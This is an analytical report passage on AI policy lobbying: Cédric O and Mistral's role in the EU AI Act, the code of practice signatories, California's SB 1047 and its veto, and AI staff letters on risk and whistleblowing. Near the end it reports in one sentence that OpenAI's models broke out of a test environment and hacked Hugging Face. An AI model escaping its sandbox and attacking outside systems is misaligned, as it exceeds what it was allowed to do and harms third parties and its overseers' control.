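O told the hearing in May 2026 that his positions had not changed at all, and he offered to send quotations to prove it. He said the law had changed instead. He still thinks the original proposal was balanced because it regulated what people do with AI, whereas he said the later rules applied to the technology itself, whether a model was used to study clouds or to recommend cat videos. He said there are no rules for hammers, only a rule against hitting people with them. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer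 does not decide where to strike.

His defence is plausible, because "more regulation" in 2022 need not have meant regulation of models, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. But he said that the provisions he objected to entered the text in September 2023, and the letter he signed that June had already attacked the duties for foundation models. His position on transatlantic rules also changed. In 2022 he was willing to regulate even if that created a gap between European and American rules, whereas in 2023 he signed a letter that made a transatlantic framework a priority. That shift suited a start-up competing with American developers, but the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain it, since it made falling behind look much more damaging.

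Some of his testimony went against his current interests. O's new company sells parents AI products for education. He regretted that the EU was about to delay its rules for high-risk uses, including those involving children, although he acknowledged they were bad for his business. He also said that the rules for models were no problem for a company as well funded as Mistral, but that small firms would suffer. This makes it less likely that he simply adopts whatever position makes him money. It is weaker evidence about his motives in 2023, when he had a new stake in Mistral and the rules were still open.

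His inside knowledge also has limits. When Chatelain asked him which articles of the Act caused trouble, he could not recall. He said that developers of models above the compute threshold must ask for authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission, which is much less onerous.

There is a separate dispute over whether O was allowed to take the role at all. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that the HATVP, the French authority that polices conflicts of interest among former ministers, had barred him for three years from lobbying the government or owning shares in the technology sector. Corporate Europe Observatory put his reported gain from Mistral shares at €23 million. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the HATVP had confirmed that year that it had opened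 a file on him. Opening a file is not a finding that he broke the rules, and even a clear breach would not show whether the shares changed his mind.

### What the French government said

In December 2023 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing France's position to weaken the Act. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that the HATVP was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest, and that the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports both the accusation and the reply. According to Digital Watch, Barrot also argued that technological leadership comes before economic and political power, so France should back European AI against the large American companies.

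A government can hold that view without any lobbying, and the view makes Mistral's interest hard to separate from the national interest as French ministers saw it. France's later conduct suggests that its position did not depend on O himself. In January 2026, almost two years after his advisory role ended, the government was still looking for allies to make deeper changes to the Act, according to *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026). That does not rule out the influence of Mistral, which was a much bigger company by then.

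### The people who wanted binding rules

On November 28, 2023, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that didn't cover foundation models would be a historic failure. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had signed earlier letters calling for regulation or warning of extinction, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. Altman and Elon Musk had also signed such letters.

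These people had ties too. Musk founded a competing developer, xAI, in the same year, and a rule that slowed OpenAI could have helped him. Bengio later chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, so the rules he had asked for brought him a public role. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and Corporate Europe Observatory have no product to protect, but they depend on donors who support their view of corporate power. That is a reason to check their conclusions, and much of what they report can be checked. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its further claim that companies "captured" the process is a judgement about what those meetings changed.

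### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map such influence more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and the "revolving door" to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods, around the final AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

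The paper counted 249 instances. The most common arguments defending the companies' conduct were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). O's move to Mistral is one of its examples of the revolving door.

The totals depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appears in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appears in 24% and 5%, respectively. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, and at first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, which doesn't show that another team would reach the same answers.

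Press reports can establish that a meeting, a job move or a public argument took place, and coding them can show which kinds of conduct journalists write about most. They can't give the rate of lobbying, since most lobbying never reaches the news, and a count of instances can't show that lobbying changed a law. Any of the 249 instances may fall short of capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

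The mechanisms can cover companies on either side of a bill, since a company that complains about a rule may be classed as "playing victim" and one that presents itself as a guardian of safety may be classed as "ethics washing". Researchers would have stronger evidence of influence if they compared dated drafts of a law with the requests officials received between drafts, as TIME did with OpenAI's paper, and also looked for requests that officials refused.

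### Who signed the code of practice

The Act left many details of the duties for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that companies and the US government lobbied over the drafts. According to Euronews (2025), two campaign groups claimed that large technology companies had more access to the drafting than others, and the Commission denied it.

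The table gives the choices of seven developers by August 2025, based on the Commission's list of signatories and the companies' public statements.

| Developer | Home and main models in 2025 | Choice | Position it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US, closed | Signed in full | The code promotes transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | US, mostly closed | Signed in full | Part of its commitment to offer secure, accessible models in Europe |
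| Google | US, mostly closed | Signed in full | Feared slower approvals, exposed trade secrets and departures from copyright law |
| Microsoft | US, mixed | Signed in full | Wanted to be supportive and welcomed talks with the EU's AI Office |
| Mistral | France, mixed | Signed in full | Its founders had just joined a call to pause the Act |
| xAI | US, mostly closed | Safety and security chapter only | The rest harms innovation, and the copyright terms overreach |
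| Meta | US, open-weight | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act |

Neither nationality nor business model predicts these choices well. Meta, which published the weights of its main models, refused to sign, but IBM, another American company with open-weight models, signed in full, as did Mistral. Most of the American developers signed. Already having a safety framework does not explain the pattern either, because Meta had published one in February 2025. Of these seven companies, one refused and one signed only in part, so almost any theory about the holdouts would rest on the circumstances of those two.

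A signature is also poor evidence that a company wanted the rules. The Act's duties applied to everyone, and the Commission offered signatories a simpler way to show that they complied. Mistral's founders belonged to a group of European companies that asked for a pause in July 2025, BeBeez reported. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, had brought the group together. Mistral signed the code the same month. Doing both makes sense for a company that dislikes a law but expects it to take effect.

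### From signatures to enforcement

Lobbying continued after the code. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. The pressure for delay succeeded mainly on the duties for high-risk uses. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

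The duties for general-purpose models stayed, and on August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code, as well as to Mistral, which signed it. Signing did not commit Mistral to defending the law in the next round of amendments.

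## California's SB 1047: who took which side in 2024

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Most of the large American developers, two prominent investors and some of the best-known AI researchers took a public position on the bill within a few months, and many explained their reasons in letters. Their stances are therefore easier to compare with their ties than those in the EU dispute, where much of the argument happened in private meetings.

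### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have followed inflation. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said that no existing system met the definition (Pillay and Booth, 2024, *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*).

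Most of the duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

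The developer's duties depended on the stage a model had reached:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions if necessary.
- Before using or releasing the model, it had to test for critical harms and take reasonable care to prevent them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them.
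- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation harmed someone or put public safety at imminent risk, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53, the law California passed a year later. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

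The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which the legislature would still have had to fund.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could own shares or have any other financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a firm the bill didn't cover.

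### How the bill changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions of the bill between May and August 22, so a criticism from July may not apply to the version Newsom received. Sharon Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) reported that in July the bill still required developers to certify their compliance to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

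By then, Wiener had changed the bill in response to criticism from open-source developers, who publish their models or code for others to use. Pillay and Booth reported that the original developer no longer had to be able to shut down a model outside its control, and faced less liability if others heavily modified the model. The legislature also expanded the whistleblower protections after a letter from current and former OpenAI and Google staff, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

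The largest changes came in August, after Anthropic had asked for them. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It wanted the state to hold companies liable if a catastrophe happened and their safety plan had been inadequate, rather than prescribe how they prevent one. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares some of the company's requests with the final text.

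| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a board and an existing agency received some of its powers |
| No penalties before harm, except for missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines only after harm or when public safety is at imminent risk; court orders possible earlier |
| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Included |
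| Remove rules on uniform pricing of models and computing | Removed |
| Remove mentions of perjury | Removed |
| Remove customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Kept |
| Restrict whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the safety plan | Protection stayed broad and covered contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

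One developer that the bill would regulate therefore visibly influenced its text. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, that would be regulatory capture only if the changes went against the public interest, and whether they did is disputed. Removing most fines that could be imposed before harm occurred weakened the bill, but it also removed the risk that officials would punish companies for ignoring guidance that turned out to be wrong.

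Defending the bill in a letter to two investors, Wiener had insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. In its own letter, Anthropic read the bill as allowing large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. The August amendments narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, which suggests that Anthropic's reading was correct.

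The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He argued that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He wrote that any future law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

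Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a bill can burden harmless uses of a large model and also miss a dangerous small one. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to change the bill.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill overlap only partly with the companies' reasons for opposing it. He shared the opponents' view that the law should consider how people use AI. But OpenAI's main argument was that Congress should regulate frontier models, while Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also did not mention open-source models, a central concern of Meta and several academics, in his veto message.

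The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the bill's supporters and drew on anonymous sources among them, considered Newsom's veto message a pretext. It argued that nobody had opposed the bill for sparing small models, since opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would be exempt. It suspected the influence of the investor Ron Conway, who had donated $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The donation probably gave Conway access to Newsom, but it doesn't show that Conway changed his mind. The blog also acknowledged that Conway's reasons for opposing the bill were not fully clear.

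### Two letters from academics

On August 7, four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Their co-authors were Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor. They pointed out that the bill required no licence or permission before training or release, let developers assess their own risks, and did not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe. They argued that start-ups had little to fear because few could spend $100 million on a model.

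They also argued, less convincingly, that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This holds for a law that only makes developers pay for disasters, but SB 1047 also required tests, audits and annual statements, which cost money whether or not the risk is real. Anthropic made a similar argument for its own proposal, where it works better because a company that didn't believe in the risks could have written a short plan and accepted the consequences.

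Academics also signed a letter against the bill. According to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, the signatories were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, and postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They expected the bill to discourage the release of open models and thought its exceptions for such models did not go far enough. They also considered AI risk forecasting and the assessment of "capability" unscientific.

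That last point challenges the core of the bill. If nobody can reliably test whether a model could help build a weapon, a duty to test for it may produce paperwork but little safety. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but concluded that a law should push companies to invest in it.

CalChamber, which also opposed the bill, identifies the signatories only by university, so the letter can't show how many of them had company ties. They did have a professional stake, because university groups often can't afford to train large models and depend on those that companies publish. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also cited support from more than 70 academics in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Neither group of academics is a representative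 sample of the profession.

### Who stood where

The table gives the main participants' positions by late August 2024. It draws on their own letters and articles and on reporting by Sharon Goldman, The Markup, and Pillay and Booth.

| Person or organisation | Stance | Affiliation in 2024 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | For | University of Montreal; Mila, a research institute | Companies' voluntary promises should become law |
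| Geoffrey Hinton | For | University of Toronto (emeritus); formerly Google | The next generation of AI poses severe risks |
| Stuart Russell | For | UC Berkeley; Center for Human-Compatible AI | Same letter as Hinton |
| Lawrence Lessig | For | Harvard Law School; founder of Creative Commons | The need is urgent, and many leading AI firms are in California |
| Elon Musk | For | Founder of xAI, a developer | Supporters cite his long interest in AI safety |
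| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Developer | Companies should have safety plans and be honest about them |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Stanford; founder of World Labs, a start-up | Harm to open models, universities and small developers |
| Andrew Ng | Against | Founder of Google Brain, which he had left | Rules should target harmful applications |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Chief AI scientist at Meta | The bill is neither simple nor narrow |
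| Academics at UC campuses and elsewhere | Against | Universities | Risk forecasts are unscientific; fewer open models |
| OpenAI | Against | Developer | Congress should regulate frontier models |
| Google | Against | Developer | California would become a very unfavourable place for AI |
| Meta | Against | Developer of the open-weight Llama models | The bill deters innovation and open release |
| Y Combinator | Against | Start-up incubator | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |
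| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Venture capital firm | Less open-source development and investment |

Both camps used their opponents' ties against them, in remarks that don't help anyone decide whether the audits were a good idea. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much AI safety work. Dan Hendrycks, who led one of the bill's sponsors and advised xAI, said that venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

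The public mostly favoured the bill, though the size of the majority depended on the question. The sponsors claimed that 77% of California voters supported it. Astral Codex Ten cited a poll with wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, which found 62% in favour and 25% against.

### How well company ties predict the positions

A simple rule would be that anyone with a current stake in the AI business opposed the bill and everyone else supported it. Ng is hard to place, since he had left Google but counted himself part of "the tech world". The rule is right for 11 of the other 14 rows in the table. Guessing that everyone opposed the bill would be right for eight, so company ties do seem to help predict positions.

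The rule predicts positions less well than this suggests. LeCun worked for Meta and Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, so their positions were not independent of those companies' rows. The academic letter counts as one row, although it probably had far more signatories than the professors' letter. If each academic counted separately, the rule's prediction that people without company ties would support the bill might be wrong more often than right.

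The type of company tie also matters. Five developers in the table could expect the bill to cover their future models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk, who controlled xAI, came out in favour. The prospect of having to comply therefore predicts little by itself. Some of the strongest opposition came from Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which would have had no developer's duties under the bill. Both invested in start-ups, many of which built products on open models that larger companies released for free.

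But start-ups did not all side with their investors. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, while the bill's sponsors counted Notion, Imbue and Magic.dev as supporters. Notion used other companies' models in its products, so it could gain from a law that made those companies responsible for their models' safety. The European companies that signed the letter against the AI Act also bought models from others, but they took the opposite position.

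Astral Codex Ten argued that opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta disproved the claim that the bill was a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors. Their opposition does make it very unlikely that those three wanted this particular bill. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic and xAI, which were smaller and could have gained if a law slowed the market leaders.

### Musk and Anthropic

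Musk's support is the clearest exception, since his company was training large models in competition with OpenAI. The bill would have burdened his company, but it could have burdened his larger rivals more. His adviser Hendrycks was one of the people behind the bill, and Astral Codex Ten gives him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. The blog also describes Musk as having always been interested in AI safety, which fits a selection effect at least as well as a commercial motive.

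Anthropic became more favorable to SB 1047 over the summer. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the bill's regulation came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. In July the company asked for amendments. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

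Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators made every change it requested, and they had refused several. It could have stayed opposed without breaking its word, which makes its favourable letter more informative than if it had got everything it wanted. But Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and opposing the much milder amended bill might have damaged that reputation among its own staff and supporters.

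Complying would also have been relatively easy for Anthropic. The bill required safety plans resembling the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company already followed, and Anthropic called the burden feasible for companies like itself. It complained that some competitors had no such plan and that nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about theirs. A law would have removed any advantage those competitors gained. But this can't fully explain Anthropic's position, because OpenAI and Google had similar plans and still opposed the bill.

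Some of Anthropic's requests look like ones any employer would make. It wanted narrower whistleblower protection, arguing that the broad version could lead to leaks of trade secrets. The Markup reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned the whistleblower provisions in their long letters to legislators. Anthropic may have been more candid, or it may have gone through the bill in more detail because it expected to influence the text.

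Supporters later described Anthropic's August letter as more favorable to the bill than it was. The sponsors reported that Anthropic thought the bill good on balance, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that the company "ultimately came out in support". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with SB 1047, which it said had been "plagued" by "prescriptive technical mandates". That criticism is hard to reconcile with the August letter, in which Anthropic praised the amended SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to companies.

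### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day that Anthropic sent its own letter. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the few available specialists would spread them too thinly. It also objected to a patchwork of state laws, but accepted a role for states in areas such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

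These are reasonable arguments, and even the bill's supporters would have preferred a federal law. The two sides disagreed about what California should do while there was none. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. By its own description, one gave legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one provided researchers with AI resources and one paid for education. None of them, as described, would have required a developer to test a model or report an incident. OpenAI could therefore support federal legislation that placed little burden on it while opposing the only binding bill close to becoming law.

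### Fei-Fei Li's article and her start-up

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had earlier worked for Google, was probably the most influential academic opponent. Fortune published her article on August 6 and called her "the Godmother of AI" in the headline. Eight members of Congress later urged Newsom to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with Li. On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop new guardrails.

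Li had also founded World Labs, an AI start-up. The day after her article appeared, Pillay and Booth reported that the company was worth $1 billion and had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was publicly campaigning against the bill. Li (2024) does not mention the company or its investors, and Fortune's author note describes her only as a computer scientist. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that the statements from Congress did not mention the company or its investors either.

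Nine days later, Fortune published *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) and disclosed in its note on the author that Wiener's office had helped to place the article. Readers could therefore take into account Bengio's work with the bill's author, but not Li's investor. Fortune did mention World Labs in its news report of the veto, but by then the legislature had already voted.

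World Labs itself had little reason to fear the bill's duties. It had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024) and would have had to spend more than 40% of that on a single model before the bill applied. Li's tie to Andreessen Horowitz matters more, because the firm had many other investments and a strong public position. The record contains no evidence that the firm influenced her. It may have invested in her for her scientific work, and she may have held the same views for years.

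Even so, readers needed to know about the tie. A refusal to support a bill counts for more from an expert without ties than from an employee of a firm that opposes it. Li's refusal should fall somewhere in between, because an investor in the company she founded opposed the bill, but readers of the article had no reason to think she had any ties.

Li's tie doesn't affect whether her arguments are right, and most of them can be checked against the bill. Li wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that someone might delete. Bengio replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, an exception made for open-source developers. His description matches the final text, and Pillay and Booth reported that the exception was already in the early August version, so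 Li was wrong on this point when she published.

But the bill could still have made open models rarer for another reason. It required developers to assess whether other people's modifications could make their models dangerous, and anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. A company that couldn't rule out this danger might have decided not to publish. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the changes. Bengio himself expected compliance to be more than "a trivial box-checking exercise" for very advanced open models. He considered that justified because nobody can recall a model after its release, and he gave the example of an open model people were using to generate child sexual abuse images.

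Li also argued that developers, "particularly budding coders", could not predict every use of their models and should not be liable for misuse. Most of this objection does not apply to the bill, because few budding coders would reach its thresholds of $100 million spent on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, not against every misuse. Her argument is stronger for large developers, which may find it just as hard to foresee what others will do with their models.

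Supporters of the bill gave less of an answer to Li's argument about universities. She conceded that academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but said this would change if the government invested more in public research, as she wanted. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, also warned that coalitions of researchers or public bodies might train models large enough to be covered. Neither Bengio's article nor the professors' letter addresses this. A supporter could reply that a public model can be as dangerous as a private one and that CalCompute would have given researchers more computing power, but universities would still have had to pay for the audits.

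Li criticised the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes. Wiener had said in July that other bills in the same session dealt with such risks and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

Li wrote that she was not against AI governance and offered to work with Wiener on another bill. Her later role in the group of academics and industry experts that Newsom assembled gives this some support. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which Anthropic credits as the basis for SB 53. But SB 53, a disclosure law for the largest developers, also suited start-ups and their investors better than SB 1047 did, so her role does not show whether she acted from conviction or commercial interest.

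### What happened to the predictions

Opponents predicted that the bill would do serious damage. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress whose letter OpenAI quoted, saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Li expected the bill to be a "death knell" for academic AI. Because of the veto, nobody can test these predictions directly.

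SB 53 is only a weak test of how SB 1047 would have affected California's AI industry, because it lacks the audits and the shutdown duty that opponents of SB 1047 objected to. If the industry continues to do well under SB 53, that will not show that it would have done well under the stricter bill, although companies leaving would be evidence against both bills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was too early to judge the new laws' effects.

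Other reasons to doubt the predicted exodus don't depend on later events. The professors pointed out that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up its Californian customers. Wiener said that people had predicted a similar exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law and that it never happened, although he was not a neutral source.

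Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. But three of the six best open models in the ranking he cited already came from China, so a Chinese lead a year later would not have shown that the bill was to blame.

OpenAI's 2024 warning about a patchwork of state laws has so far come true only in part, since New York largely copied California's law while Illinois went further.

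The four professors who supported the bill also made predictions. They wrote that striking out its basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become more evident "within a year", when developers released the next, more capable generation of systems. They did not say what those systems would have to do to show this, so the prediction is hard to judge. Their claim that Congress was gridlocked has held up better. In December 2026, more than two years later, Congress was still debating which duties a federal law should contain.

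## Employees who publicly disagree with their company

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but some of their staff signed a statement supporting it. When employees publicly contradict their company like this, their salaries and shares did not decide their views on regulation, though these ties may have kept others from speaking out.

Staff at frontier developers published three prominent letters between 2024 and 2026. The letters differ a good deal in how far the signers went against their employers.

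| | A Right to Warn | Statement on SB 1047 | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | September 2024 | July 2026 |
| Signers | 13 | 113 to about 120 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Current staff | 5 (38%) | 37 (about a third) at companies opposing the bill, plus staff of other companies | All |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | Some | 267 (24%) |
| Request | Freedom to criticise employers over risks | Support for the bill | US support for tools to slow AI development if necessary |
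| Employers' position | OpenAI had just withdrawn terms that punished criticism | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising their concerns with anyone outside the company.

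They asked the companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to stop threatening critics' vested benefits, such as shares already earned, but did not back a bill. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. If those channels failed, they wanted staff to be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation.

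The demand about vested benefits stemmed from OpenAI's exit papers. In May 2024 Vox reported that these papers made departing staff promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. While the terms applied, a former employee's silence was little evidence of what they thought.

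Current staff seem to have felt less free to speak than former staff. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. If the six anonymous signers among these eleven had been picked at random, they would have included all four current employees only about one time in 22. The only current employee of either company who signed by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. But the 13 signers had chosen to write a letter about speech constraints, so their signatures can't show how common such fears were.

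The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in 2025. A California State Senate press release described the bill as protecting employees who reveal evidence of critical risks or violations. The law as signed covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press or the public, an option the signers of the 2024 letter had wanted as a last resort.

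### Staff who backed a bill their employers opposed

On September 9, 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047 while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models may soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

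Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number of signers at 113. It cited a San Francisco Standard count of 37 who worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The headline therefore fits about a third of the signers. Others had left those companies or worked for one that viewed the bill more favourably. The latter included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the head of legal at Musk's xAI.

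Those 37 people are the best evidence in the three letters that a company tie does not determine a person's stance. They contradicted their employers on a specific bill while it could still become law. Their view that testing is feasible may also rest on inside knowledge. The academics who opposed SB 1047 had called assessing AI capabilities unscientific, and people at companies that do such assessments are well placed to judge that. But the 37 also had some personal interest in the bill, because its whistleblower protections would have covered them and any who worked on safety could have expected their teams to become more important.

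### A statement the companies endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Its signers warned that once AI research is automated, AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

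A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

Most of these people were not disagreeing with their company when they signed. On the first day, 863 of the 1,134 signers (76%) worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies then issued supportive statements, quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording that employees signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

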